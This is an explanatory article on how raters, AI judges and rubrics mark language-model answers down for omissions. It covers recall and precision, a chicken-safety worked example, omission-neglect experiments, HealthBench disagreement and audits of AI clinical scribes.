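# Marking answers down for what they leave out: raters' expectations, reference answers and rubrics

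## What does it mean to mark an answer down for what it leaves out?

Developers of language models need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. When a question has a single right answer, as in arithmetic or a multiple-choice test, a program can check the response against a key. But most requests to chatbots, such as those for advice, an explanation or a summary of a long document, have no key, so the response has to be judged by either a rater, a person who scores responses, or an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare them. Some evaluators see only the question and the response. Others also get a reference answer, which is an example answer to compare the response with, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with weights.

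Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, is a typical case. Li, Chiang and colleagues picked its 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into a public chatbot site (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). A new model answers all 500, and an AI judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on a five-point scale. These comparisons determine the new model's win rate and its rank.

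*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) mentions that single verdicts are also used in safety reviews, in release decisions and as preference labels, which record the better of two answers and which developers use to train models. Scores can also be used directly as a reward in training, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A scorer who always takes a mark off for leaving out a particular detail is therefore pushing the model to include it, whether or not the people who ask the question want it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, note that language models increasingly write the answer keys and rubrics behind such rewards.

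### Omissions and commission errors

An omission is relevant content that a response leaves out. A commission error is a false, misleading or unwanted statement in the response. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) classifies the errors that experts noticed in AI answers about research papers, and it applies both codes to an answer that has both faults.

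Omissions can do real damage, so ignoring them would also be a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes, software that drafts clinical notes from doctors' consultations. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors those audits found. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, scores harm from omissions and from commission errors separately. For all six models tested, the average omission harm was higher. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission harm and 0.09 for commission harm. An AI judge gave those scores, and the benchmark was designed to catch omissions, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary medical questions.

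To put numbers on the two faults, evaluators borrow a pair of ratios from the study of search engines. Call the expected content E. This is the list of points, written down or only in the rater's head, against which the evaluator judges an omission. Call the points that the response makes R. Then

recall = |R ∩ E| / |E|

precision = |R ∩ E| / |R|

where the bars mean "the number of points in" and R ∩ E is the set of points that appear in both. Recall is the share of the expected content that the response covers. Precision is the share of the response that the evaluator wanted. Chen and colleagues, who use the same formulas to score answer keys, combine the two into one figure called F1, which equals 2|R ∩ E| / (|R| + |E|) and can never exceed twice the smaller of the two ratios.

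Fact-checking tools use a slightly different precision. They split a response into small claims and compute the share that a trusted source supports, so they do not need E. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) points out the drawback that the result carries no information about claims the response should have contained but did not.

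*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response to the question of how many planets the solar system has. If the response names all of them but doesn't give the number, it contains nothing false. The researchers built thousands of test cases by having a language model write paragraph-long answers and then delete or falsify the most important piece of information in each. On questions with a single answer, deleting the key fact barely changed average precision, which was 82.6% for the intact responses and 82.8% after the deletion, but falsifying it lowered precision to 76.6%. Recall fell from 27.7% to 19.1% when the fact was deleted.

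Intact answers to one-fact questions started with a recall of only 28%. The scorer was counting nuggets, single facts that it marks as present or missing, and it had drawn up an average of twelve per question from a set of source documents. Most of the facts it marked as missing were therefore ones that nobody had asked for.

### Why an omission needs a list

A reviewer can find false statements in an answer by checking each statement against a reliable source. The text doesn't show which omissions to check for, and every answer leaves out nearly everything. Most omissions aren't faults. A reply about cooking chicken, for example, doesn't need to mention the capital of Peru. To tell which omissions are faults, the reviewer needs a list of what the answer is expected to contain.

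Marking an answer down for an omission is difficult because, as Fox and colleagues write, "an omission leaves no text to point at". Chen and colleagues make the same observation about answer keys. A reviewer can see and challenge a wrong item in a key, but has to write the key again to find a missing one.

Marking omissions is awkward even in translation, where the original text serves as a list of what should be there. Under the guidelines in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators highlight each error where it occurs in the translation. They can't highlight missing content, so they mark an extra word, MISSING, instead. Annotators for *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors in Sinitic languages, type the missing content into the translation and then highlight what they typed.

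An older method, from *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations*, plots positions in the original text along the horizontal axis and the matching positions in the translation along the vertical axis. The line climbs steadily where the translator has kept everything and runs almost flat where the translator has skipped a passage, because that stretch of the original corresponds to hardly any of the translation. The method requires an original to compare against, which someone scoring a chatbot's answer to an open question usually doesn't have.

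### Where the list comes from

The expected content can come from the question, from some outside standard, or from the answer that the rater would have written.

A question can itself specify what an answer must include. "How many planets are in the solar system?" asks only for a number. One evaluation prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes the rule that the output should contain neither more nor less than the user's instruction asks for. This rule works well for narrow questions but gives far less guidance on a request like "Tell me about George Washington". Wanner and colleagues remark that, for biographies in general, nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace or their accomplishments.

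Outside standards include rubrics, reference answers and source documents. HealthBench, a benchmark of healthcare conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. Jiang and colleagues report that each criterion has its own weight, which is negative for harmful content. Other people can read such a list and argue with it, but it can still be a bad list. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. They built their own lists from the transcripts instead, but concede that these require more than a clinician would write, since a concise note can properly leave some facts out. Marking against a reference answer may also favour responses that merely resemble it (reference bias).

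The last source of expectations is the rater's own answer. This is unusually visible in Arena-Hard, whose standard instructions tell the AI judge to write its own answer before giving a verdict, and to consider missing information among other things. Writing an answer first is sensible for a mathematics or coding problem, since a judge that has worked through the problem is presumably more likely to catch a wrong result. But an open question has many acceptable answers, and the judge may fault the two answers it is comparing for leaving out any point that it happened to include in its own.

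It is hard to say how much this affects the verdicts. Yorke ran Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge, once with the standard criteria and once with criteria that put accuracy first and drop the judge's own answer. The overall score moved by half a point. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 26.9% of individual prompts, but most of that is noise, because the judge changes its outcome on about a fifth of prompts even when the instructions stay the same. That leaves an excess of 6.7 percentage points. Since the two sets of instructions differ in several respects, the experiment doesn't show whether the judge's own answer caused that excess.

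A human rater needs no instruction to think of a better answer, and usually leaves no record of having done so.

### One answer, three lists

Suppose someone asks what internal temperature makes chicken safe to eat, and the response is "165 °F (74 °C), measured in the thickest part". The question asks only for the temperature, and the response correctly gives both the temperature and the place to measure it. Rater A would have covered four points and rater B three, and each marks the response against the points they would have covered.

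| List | Expected content | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | temperature | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Rater A | temperature; where to measure; resting time; colour is no guide | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Rater B | temperature; do not wash raw chicken; chill leftovers | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.40 |

The same response gets full marks, half marks or a third of the marks for coverage, depending on which list of expected points it is marked against. F1 hides part of this disagreement because it combines coverage with a penalty for extra points. The response gets the same F1 against the question's list, where it covers every point and adds one, as it does against rater A's list, where it covers half the points and adds none.

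Asking raters to compare two responses does not solve the problem. Suppose the second response is "165 °F. Don't wash raw chicken, and put leftovers in the fridge within two hours." Rater A gives it 1 of 4 and prefers the first response. Rater B gives it 3 of 3 and prefers it to the first. Judged only on what the question asks for, both responses score 1 of 1. If these verdicts were used as preference labels, a model trained on rater A's would learn to explain thermometers, and one trained on rater B's would learn to talk about leftovers.

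Some of the raters' extra points are better than others. The US government's chart *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature* gives 165 °F for all poultry and no resting time. It gives a three-minute rest for steaks, roasts and chops of beef or pork, and USDA, the US agriculture department, gives the same rest for whole cuts of pork, lamb, veal and beef. Rater A probably carried over a rule from other meats, and took off a quarter of the marks for omitting a resting time that the official advice on chicken does not include. The point about colour is better supported, since meat browns quickly on a grill, which is one reason USDA advises using a thermometer. Rater B's additions are also sound, though they cover a subject the asker did not raise. CDC, the US public health agency, advises in *Chicken and Food Poisoning* that raw chicken does not need washing and that leftovers should go in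 the fridge within two hours.

### What the score measures

All three recall figures are calculated correctly, but reading any of them as a measure of the response's quality is a problem. The score may track how closely the response matches what the rater would have written, rather than how well it serves the person who asked.

These often go together. A rater who knows the subject may know what the asker needs better than the asker does. Chicken at 165 °F can still look underdone, so a cook who judges by colour would benefit from rater A's fourth point without having thought to ask for it. In medicine, where the stakes are higher, Jiang and colleagues name the unmentioned red-flag diagnosis and the overlooked contraindication as recognised sources of harm. A scorer who considered only the literal question would not penalise such omissions.

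Exam designers have dealt with this problem for decades under the heading of validity. The profession's standards, quoted in Petersen's *Validity* (2024), define validity as how far evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score for a given use. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the quality the tester wants to measure (the "construct"). Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gives the example of a test of subject knowledge written in such difficult prose that poor readers lose marks for things they know.

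If what is being measured is usefulness to the asker, rater A's deduction for resting time is construct-irrelevant variance. The fact-checking score that stayed at 83% when the answer itself was gone shows the opposite defect. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation, meaning that the assessment is too narrow and misses something that matters. He held that both threats operate in every assessment, so correcting one in raters does not prevent the other.

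He also warned that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics could be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but under the US teachers' standards of the time it was part of a broader ability called "mathematical power". In the chicken example, a developer who wants a thorough kitchen-safety assistant could defend rater B's list, but one who wants direct answers to direct questions could not. Until the developer decides which of these the score should measure, nobody can tell whether rater B has found a fault in the response or only a difference of taste.

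## Do people mark answers down for details they would have added themselves?

The chicken example depends on both raters noticing what the answer left out. Experiments in consumer psychology suggest that people often don't notice when relevant information is missing, a tendency researchers call omission neglect. If it carries over to scoring, raters should usually score incomplete answers too high, and raters as demanding as A and B should be rare.

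### What people fail to notice

In *The role of prior knowledge and missing information in multiattribute evaluation*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) gave participants a description of a camera that listed either a few good features or many. People with little or moderate knowledge of cameras were about equally favorable and confident in both cases, even though the missing features mattered to them. They gave more moderate ratings only once they were aware that features were missing.

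Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, looked for an explanation. They had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the rest about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the comments away and asked each student to name the four to eight features that matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the other four.

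Most of these students apparently had no firm list of what matters in a bicycle, so they took one from the description. Someone scoring a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject may likewise take the expected points from the answer itself, and is then unlikely to find any missing. Part of the effect may arise because listeners in ordinary conversation assume that a speaker mentions whatever is relevant. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because students who knew a lot about bicycles presumably make the same assumption but did not show a reliable effect.

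People can also know that information is missing and hold it against someone only slightly, or not at all. Sah and Read (2020), in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, asked 493 online participants to imagine choosing a doctor. Participants were told that patients had rated every doctor in the city from 0 to 100 on five qualities, such as trustworthiness and availability, but they saw only four of Dr Y's ratings and had to guess the fifth. When the researchers said they had removed it at random, the average guess was 77.0. When they said Dr Y had not provided it, the average was 75.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Guesses were clearly lower only when participants were told that Dr Y had "refused" to provide the rating, and they still averaged 70.4.

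In a second experiment, 1,104 participants said how likely they were to choose a doctor, again from 0 to 100. They were about as willing to choose a doctor whose profile simply lacked a trustworthiness rating as one with a middling rating of 75. The average likelihood was 34.6 when the rating was 52, almost the lowest possible, and 49.4 when a note said the doctor had refused to give the rating. A doctor with a bad rating would therefore do better to withhold it, even if the profile disclosed the refusal. If raters treat chatbot answers in the same way, an answer is marked down less for leaving out an awkward fact than for stating it.

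In *More than Meets the Eye* (1985), however, participants evaluated televisions less favourably the more information was missing. The experiment's design may explain the different result. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues observe that the amount of information affects people's judgements when the same person sees several items described at different lengths, but often has no effect when each person sees only one.

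They tested this with 83 students and a car advertised by its price and three good features. Students who saw the car on its own rated it 1.29 on average, on a scale from −4 to +4. Those who also saw a second car, described by its price and six other good features, rated the first car 0.66 on average. Unlike the first group, they did not favour the first car's features when they listed what matters in a car.

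Raters who compare two responses are in the same position as the students who saw two cars, because details in one response can also lead them to expect those details in the other. A rater who would never have thought of leftovers can read "put leftovers in the fridge within two hours" in one response about chicken, then see its absence from the other as a fault. This would particularly affect preference labels, which come from such comparisons.

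### Does knowledge of the subject make people stricter?

Omission neglect and over-demanding raters are compatible if the neglect mainly affects people who don't already have a list of details to look for. In the camera experiment, experts were less inclined than other participants to form a strong opinion from a short description. The bicycle experiment allows a closer look at the effect of knowledge, because the researchers also gave the students an eight-question quiz about bicycles.

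| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | Features named from the set they had read | Features named from the set they had not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The knowledgeable students named about as many features from the description as everyone else, but they also named more features from outside it, as one would expect of people who already have their own list in mind. However, there were only 18 of them, and "high knowledge" meant at least six correct answers on the quiz, which takes far less expertise than a physician has when scoring medical advice.

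A third experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it randomly assigned students one of two lists of car features. The 98 business students read about three good features of a car. Before evaluating it, each student divided 100 percentage points among the entries on their list, according to how important each was for cars in general. One list contained only the three features they had read about and an entry for "all other attributes". The other list also included six more features.

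Students with the short list gave the three described features 80.8% of the importance, while those with the long list gave them 34.7%. The car's average rating was 1.65 with the short list and 0.31 with the long one. (The paper prints these two means in an order that contradicts its wording, but its other results leave little doubt about which is which.) Both groups got the same description of the car, so thinking about a longer list was enough to make the car look worse.

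The mechanism is less certain than the effect. If the longer list lowers ratings by making the described features seem less important, students within each group who gave those features less weight should have rated the car lower. They tended to, but the tendency was weak enough to be chance (p = 0.11). Sah and Read also tested whether drawing attention to a gap changes a choice. Some participants estimated the missing trustworthiness rating before saying how likely they were to choose the doctor, and others afterwards. The order made no reliable difference (p = 0.07), although the gap was already visible in most of the profiles.

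A lower rating can also be fair. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues regard the lower rating of the car as the better judgement, because three good features are not much to go on when buying one. A knowledgeable rater who marks down an answer for omitting a drug interaction may likewise be correcting a rating that would otherwise be too high. These experiments suggest that people with a list notice more omissions, but they don't establish whether those people also take marks off for leaving out things that nobody needed.

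### Raters who want more than the question asked

Ratings of AI answers provide some direct examples. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Ten of the questions were about public events, seven were about everyday problems, and six were designed to mislead the chatbots, for instance by asking about things that did not exist.

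One question was which public health problem had marred the 2024 Olympic Games. An evaluator objected that "there were several. The AI agent only lists one", although the question asked for only one. Much like rater A with the chicken answer, the evaluator knew more than the question required and expected the answer to include it. In another comment, an evaluator called an answer "too brief", though the researchers who analysed the ratings thought it was clear and complete.

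The evaluators didn't agree about what was missing, either. On a question about planning a journey, one gave the answer the lowest score for relevance because it had no train schedule. A second gave a middling score and mentioned the lack of a timetable and travel costs, while the third gave full marks and made no comment. Both complaints were about completeness, but they went into the score for relevance. Oliveira and colleagues found many such mix-ups, including evaluators who used the score for correctness to judge an answer's depth. A developer could therefore take a low correctness score as a sign of false statements when the evaluator had marked the answer down for leaving something out.

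All three evaluators tended to want fuller explanations than the question asked for. They also tended to treat dense answers and large numbers of references as signs of quality, regardless of whether the references were any good. Yet they failed to report serious faults. When asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

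This is weak evidence for a general claim. The three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the researchers report examples and tendencies without counting how often an evaluator asked for extra content. The researchers also had expectations of their own, which may have affected which answers they judged complete. And most of the behaviour they describe could come from a preference for longer answers rather than for particular details the evaluators would have added themselves. The Olympics comment fits a preference for particular details better, but the complaint about brevity fits either explanation.

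### Ratings without the source

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, measured raters' preferences separately from the task of judging whether a computer-written summary of a news article covers the important information. They also asked raters to score summaries without seeing the article, so the raters could not check what had been left out.

The researchers compared four ways of scoring summaries from twelve systems on 100 articles. In three of them, raters gave a score from 1 to 5. In the fourth, they broke a human-written reference summary into single facts, and raters marked each fact as present or absent. The score was the share of facts present, with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference. The table shows correlations across the twelve systems' average scores, where 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are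 unrelated.

| What the raters judged | Correlation with scores given after seeing the article | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 0.926 | 0.833 |
| The summary against the article | (same scores) | 0.875 |
| Similarity to a reference summary | −0.247 | −0.550 |
| Presence of the reference's facts | −0.093 | −0.296 |

Showing raters the article hardly changed which systems they preferred. Length seems to explain only part of this. Raters liked longer summaries in both conditions, and longer summaries usually do cover more, but with length held constant, the published figures still imply a correlation of about 0.74 between the scores with and without the article. That estimate is rough because there were only twelve systems, but it suggests that raters carried over other preferences too.

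These are averages over many raters, so they mostly capture tastes that raters share. A smaller analysis by Liu and colleagues is more useful for studying individual expectations. They took four raters who had each scored around 20 examples and tried to predict the score each rater gave a summary after seeing the article. The rater's own score for the same summary without the article correlated with that score at 0.404 on average. The average score of the other raters, who had also seen the article, correlated with it at only 0.188, even though an average of several people's scores is normally less noisy than one person's.

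Four raters are very few, and a person who remembers giving a summary 4 out of 5 may give it 4 again to be consistent. The data also don't show what the raters' preferences were. They could have been about wording or tone and had nothing to do with content that the raters would have included themselves. But Liu and colleagues do show that a score can look like a judgement of coverage and still depend heavily on preferences that the rater had before seeing the material to be covered.

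### How much of a score belongs to the rater?

Far more data exist for medicine. HealthBench's developers tested how consistently people apply its physician-written criteria by having 186 physicians grade responses against 34 shared criteria. Each physician read a conversation, a response and one criterion, and decided whether the response met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements, which cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. Usually two physicians graded each combination, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

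The analysis treats each judgement, scored 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", as a sum:

judgement = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + residual

It then works out how much each part contributes to the variance, a measure of how widely the judgements are spread.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

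Physicians evidently differ little in overall severity, though a 2.4% share of the variance makes the difference look smaller than it is. The variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.066. If an average physician passes 76% of cases, one who is stricter by a standard deviation passes about 69%. That gap could matter if a developer had one model graded by a lenient physician and another by a strict one, but it matters much less when many physicians share the grading.

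However, a rater's overall severity is a poor measure of their personal expectations. Suppose rater A gives the answer about thermometers 8 out of 10 and the answer about leftovers 6, while rater B gives them 6 and 8. Both raters average 7, so neither is stricter, and both answers also average 7. The rater's share of the variance is zero and all the variance is residual, even though the scores differ only because the raters expect different details.

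Personal expectations could account for much of the 81.8%, but this residual also includes differences between responses on which the physicians agreed. The sum has no term for the quality of a particular response, so when both physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference goes into the residual. We can estimate how much of the residual this explains from the disagreement rate. For two yes-or-no judgements of the same case, the average variance within the case is half the rate of disagreement, or about 0.11 here. That leaves a little over a quarter of the residual for differences on which the physicians agreed. Disagreement about particular cases then makes up about 60% of all the variance in the judgements, which is the most that case-by-case expectations could explain in these data.

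The true figure must be lower, because people also disagree with their own earlier judgments. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement would disappear or reverse if they graded again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. The pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time.

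Borgohain and Mariathas mention a better clue to stable personal standards, but only among their limitations. When they allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, this took over half of the criterion's 15.8% share. Half of that share is about 8%, more than three times the share for overall severity. Physicians seem to have consistent views about particular criteria. This could be because a physician always wants a certain kind of advice spelled out, or because they read the wording of a criterion differently.

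Physicians who graded a case in their own specialty were no more likely to disagree with a colleague than those who graded outside it. But the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases assigned to them, and they warn that such a weak test could have missed a real effect. A specialist could also be stricter without disagreeing more often, if the other grader was equally strict.

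### Missing context

The clearest pattern is that graders disagreed more often when the conversation itself left something out. For some of the conversations, physicians working as a group had separately labeled the kind of uncertainty involved. Graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% with genuine medical uncertainty, and 28.0% where the uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing. The odds of disagreement in that last group were 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty. A narrower label, for conversations without enough context, was associated with a smaller increase in disagreement, from 25.8% to 35.3%.

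One plausible reading is that graders fill in missing details themselves. If a message doesn't give the patient's age or current medication, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another someone on blood thinners, so they will expect different things from the response. This fits the HealthBench results, where criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement of the seven groups, at 30.0%. But nobody recorded what the physicians pictured. The uncertainty labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it comes from something else.

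HealthBench probably understates how much room ordinary ratings leave for raters' own lists of what an answer should include, because its physicians judged answers against criteria someone else had written. A physician who would have added a further warning could deduct a mark for its absence only by reading the criterion strictly. Liu and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.22 when raters judged freely how well a summary covered an article, and 0.76 when they checked for listed facts. The tasks and rating scales differed, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large. The people who wrote the list of facts had already settled much of what raters could otherwise have disagreed about.

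### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether raters penalise an answer for lacking what they would have written by having them write their own answer and then rate other people's. Liu and colleagues, Oliveira and colleagues, and Borgohain and Mariathas did not do this. The car experiment with the long and short lists comes closest of those described here, but the researchers supplied the lists, which contained things that most car buyers would want to know.

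Asking raters afterwards what they would have written is a poor substitute, because they would probably borrow from the response, as the bicycle students took much of their idea of what matters from the description they had just read. A better control group would answer an unrelated question before rating, so that both groups do the same amount of work but only one has already answered the question at hand.

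Researchers would first need to check that the responses contain everything the asker needs. They could then list the optional points that appear in some raters' answers but not in others', and see whether each rater takes off more marks when a response omits their own points than when it omits other people's. Comparing raters who wrote an answer first with those who didn't would show whether writing one first makes raters stricter. Having raters score some responses twice, a few weeks apart, would show how much of the difference is only inconsistency. The experiment should also include responses that lack something essential, because writing an answer first may help raters notice important omissions too. A developer would need to know both effects before telling raters to write their own answers first.

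## When is leaving something out a real fault?

Penalizing omissions fairly requires telling essential points from optional ones. Researchers need the same distinction to test whether raters want other people's answers to include the points they would have made themselves.

There are good reasons to penalise omissions. If evaluators take marks off only for false statements, short, vague responses are the safest, and an empty one loses no marks. The people who rely on a response also have difficulty noticing what it lacks. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, point out that a doctor checking an AI-drafted note can recognise a wrong statement on reading it, but has to remember what the patient said to spot a missing one, possibly after seeing several other patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has no such memory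 to check the answer against.

### Four kinds of missing content

A response can leave out something the question asked for, something the asker needs to act safely, something without which the rest is misleading, or something that would merely have been welcome.

The test set that Wanner and colleagues built includes a clear example of a response that omits what the question asked for. The question is which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The doctored response calls him a respected warrior and spiritual figure and describes his resistance to US and Mexican military campaigns, but never mentions the Apache. A rater can see this problem without having an opinion about what makes a good biography.

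Leaving out a safety warning can be a real fault. Suppose someone writes that bleach hasn't removed the limescale in their toilet and asks what else to try. "An acidic descaler" answers the question, but acid and bleach together give off chlorine gas, so the response should also say to flush the bleach away first. The asker didn't request this warning and probably couldn't have without already knowing about the danger.

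An omission can also mislead. Suppose someone asks whether a used car has been reliable and is told that it has needed no repairs in two years. If the car spent those two years parked in a garage, the answer is true but misleading. Fox and colleagues found a similar omission in clinicians' notes, where "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. Omissions like these are close to commission errors because the response itself causes the false belief.

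A reply of just "the Apache" to the Geronimo question would leave out that he belonged to the Bedonkohe band of the Chiricahua Apache, which the undoctored response includes. Some readers would like to know that, but the shorter reply still answers the question, puts no one at risk and gives no false impression.

That is why a missing extra is a matter of preference, while an omission that leaves the asker without an answer, harms them or misleads them is a fault. Raters can argue about whether any of those things happened without mentioning what they would have written themselves. There is also always another welcome extra to add. A reply that named Geronimo's band would still lack his date of birth, his family and his later life. If every such gap counted as a fault, a longer response would nearly always be better. Raters can still prefer the fuller reply, but they shouldn't lower a score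 meant to measure faults because a response lacks extras.

It can be hard to tell a real fault from a missing extra. Rater B, who wanted the chicken answer to cover leftovers, could say that this is a safety matter too. One test is whether the omission makes the response dangerous to follow. Following the limescale advice without the warning could hurt someone. The chicken answer gives no advice about storage, so following it doesn't make the leftovers any more dangerous, and by this test rater B is asking for an extra.

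An answer can be at fault for leaving out too many optional facts, even when no single one is required. If someone says "Tell me about George Washington", the reply "He was the first US president" is clearly too thin. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, handle such cases by requiring a minimum number of items. For a question about dishes made with some ingredient, their rubric might list seven and require any two. A response is then marked down for naming fewer than two, not for leaving out the rater's favourite.

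### How auditors counted omissions in clinical notes

Of the three audits of AI scribes mentioned earlier, the two with the lowest and highest shares of omissions used very different methods to determine what was missing.

Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 outpatient appointments into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the doctor's, while one of two commercial scribes listened. The residents then looked for errors in the draft notes, and two reviewers sorted those errors into types. The researchers defined an omission as leaving out "key information" but describe no checklist, so each resident apparently decided what was key. In one example, the examination section of a note left out which ear was being described.

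These residents don't seem to have wanted more detail for its own sake, since they also reported text that was correct but irrelevant or in the wrong place, such as a note that "harped on the steroid injections which doesn't matter". Product B had fewer omissions than product A (33 against 55) but more errors of this sort (15 against 4).

Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) used a checklist in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. They recorded 14 consultations with people trained to play patients and had ChatGPT-4 write three notes from each transcript. The prompt simply asked for a clinical note in a standard format. Members of the team had each chosen the details they considered crucial, then pooled them into one checklist for each case.

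| System | Notes | Who decided what was missing | Errors per note | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 22 | the residents | 3.0 | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 22 | the residents | 2.8 | 54% |
| Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | 42 | the team's pooled checklist | 23.6 | 86.3% |

The third audit that Fox and colleagues cite, by Anderson and colleagues (2025), has a figure within the same range.

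ChatGPT-4's notes had about eight times as many errors as those from the commercial scribes. The pooled checklist probably accounts for part of the difference, though a general chatbot with a one-line prompt may well write worse notes than a specialised product. A pooled list is less likely to miss something important, but it also includes everyone's extras. In the chicken example, raters A and B each find two omissions in the response, but would find four if they pooled their lists.

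So the audits may have counted as omissions some details that the auditors merely would have included themselves. In ChatGPT-4's notes, about 20 of the 23.6 errors per note were omissions, and more than four-fifths of those would have to be mere preferences before omissions stopped being the majority. For product A, the figure is exactly four-fifths. For product B, removing 5 of the 33 omissions would be enough. The claim that most errors are omissions is therefore fairly safe for ChatGPT-4 and product A but shaky for product B.

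ChatGPT-4's inconsistency is another reason to think that many of its omissions were real faults. On average, 53% of checklist details were correct in all three notes for the same case, and nearly 30% were correct in only one or two. A writer who leaves a detail out to be concise would presumably leave it out every time.

Neither audit reports how serious each omission was, although some were plainly serious. One of ChatGPT-4's notes on a patient with pneumonia left out the recommendation to admit them to hospital. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), doctors rated the severity of errors by seven commercial scribes in eight recorded scenarios, and omissions were again the most common. In a stricter count that Fox and colleagues also report, 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes had at least one verified failure, and the largest group was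 missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

Clinicians' notes leave things out too. In 53 of the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues checked, 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies (56%) were missing facts, about the same share as for product B. An audit of only AI-written notes can show that they leave things out, but not that they do so more than clinicians' notes.

Commission errors can outnumber omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe with a camera that recorded patients' medication histories, including the name, strength and form of each medicine. Of its 46 errors in 2,160 data points, 36 were commission errors. The camera may have helped prevent omissions, but it is also much clearer what belongs in a medication history than in the record of an ordinary consultation.

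### Do long answers mostly fail by leaving things out?

Outside medicine, the broadest evidence comes from GAMUT, the benchmark by Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues. It contains 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, such as what a dish is, what goes into it and how to make it. Each question has a rubric with an average of 15.2 checks in three tiers: content a correct answer must contain, content that improves the answer, and background. For every check, an AI judge decides whether the response meets it, partly meets it, contradicts it or lacks the content altogether. The score for a tier is

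score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks that the response meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts. A response that meets six of ten checks and says nothing about the other four scores 0.60. If it gets those four wrong instead, it scores (6 − 8) / (6 + 8), or −0.14. An omission costs something, but much less than a false statement.

For all 14 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, the judge found far more omissions than contradictions. It found content missing on 28.5% to 68.3% of checks and contradictions on 2.6% to 11.5%. The omission figures are shares of all checks, although Jiang and colleagues describe them as shares of the models' failures.

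However, the comparison favours that result. GAMUT counts an omission whenever a response lacks something on the list, but counts a false statement only if it contradicts something on the list, so an invented eighth dish would not be penalised. Some content was also missing because models didn't recognise what was in the photograph. When the researchers named the subject in the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 58.7% to 73.7%.

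Many of the missing points were probably extras. The overall score gives the three tiers weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a response with all the essential content and nothing else would get about 60%. But the models left out essential content too. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score but got only 63.9% on the essential tier, which also includes penalties for contradictions.

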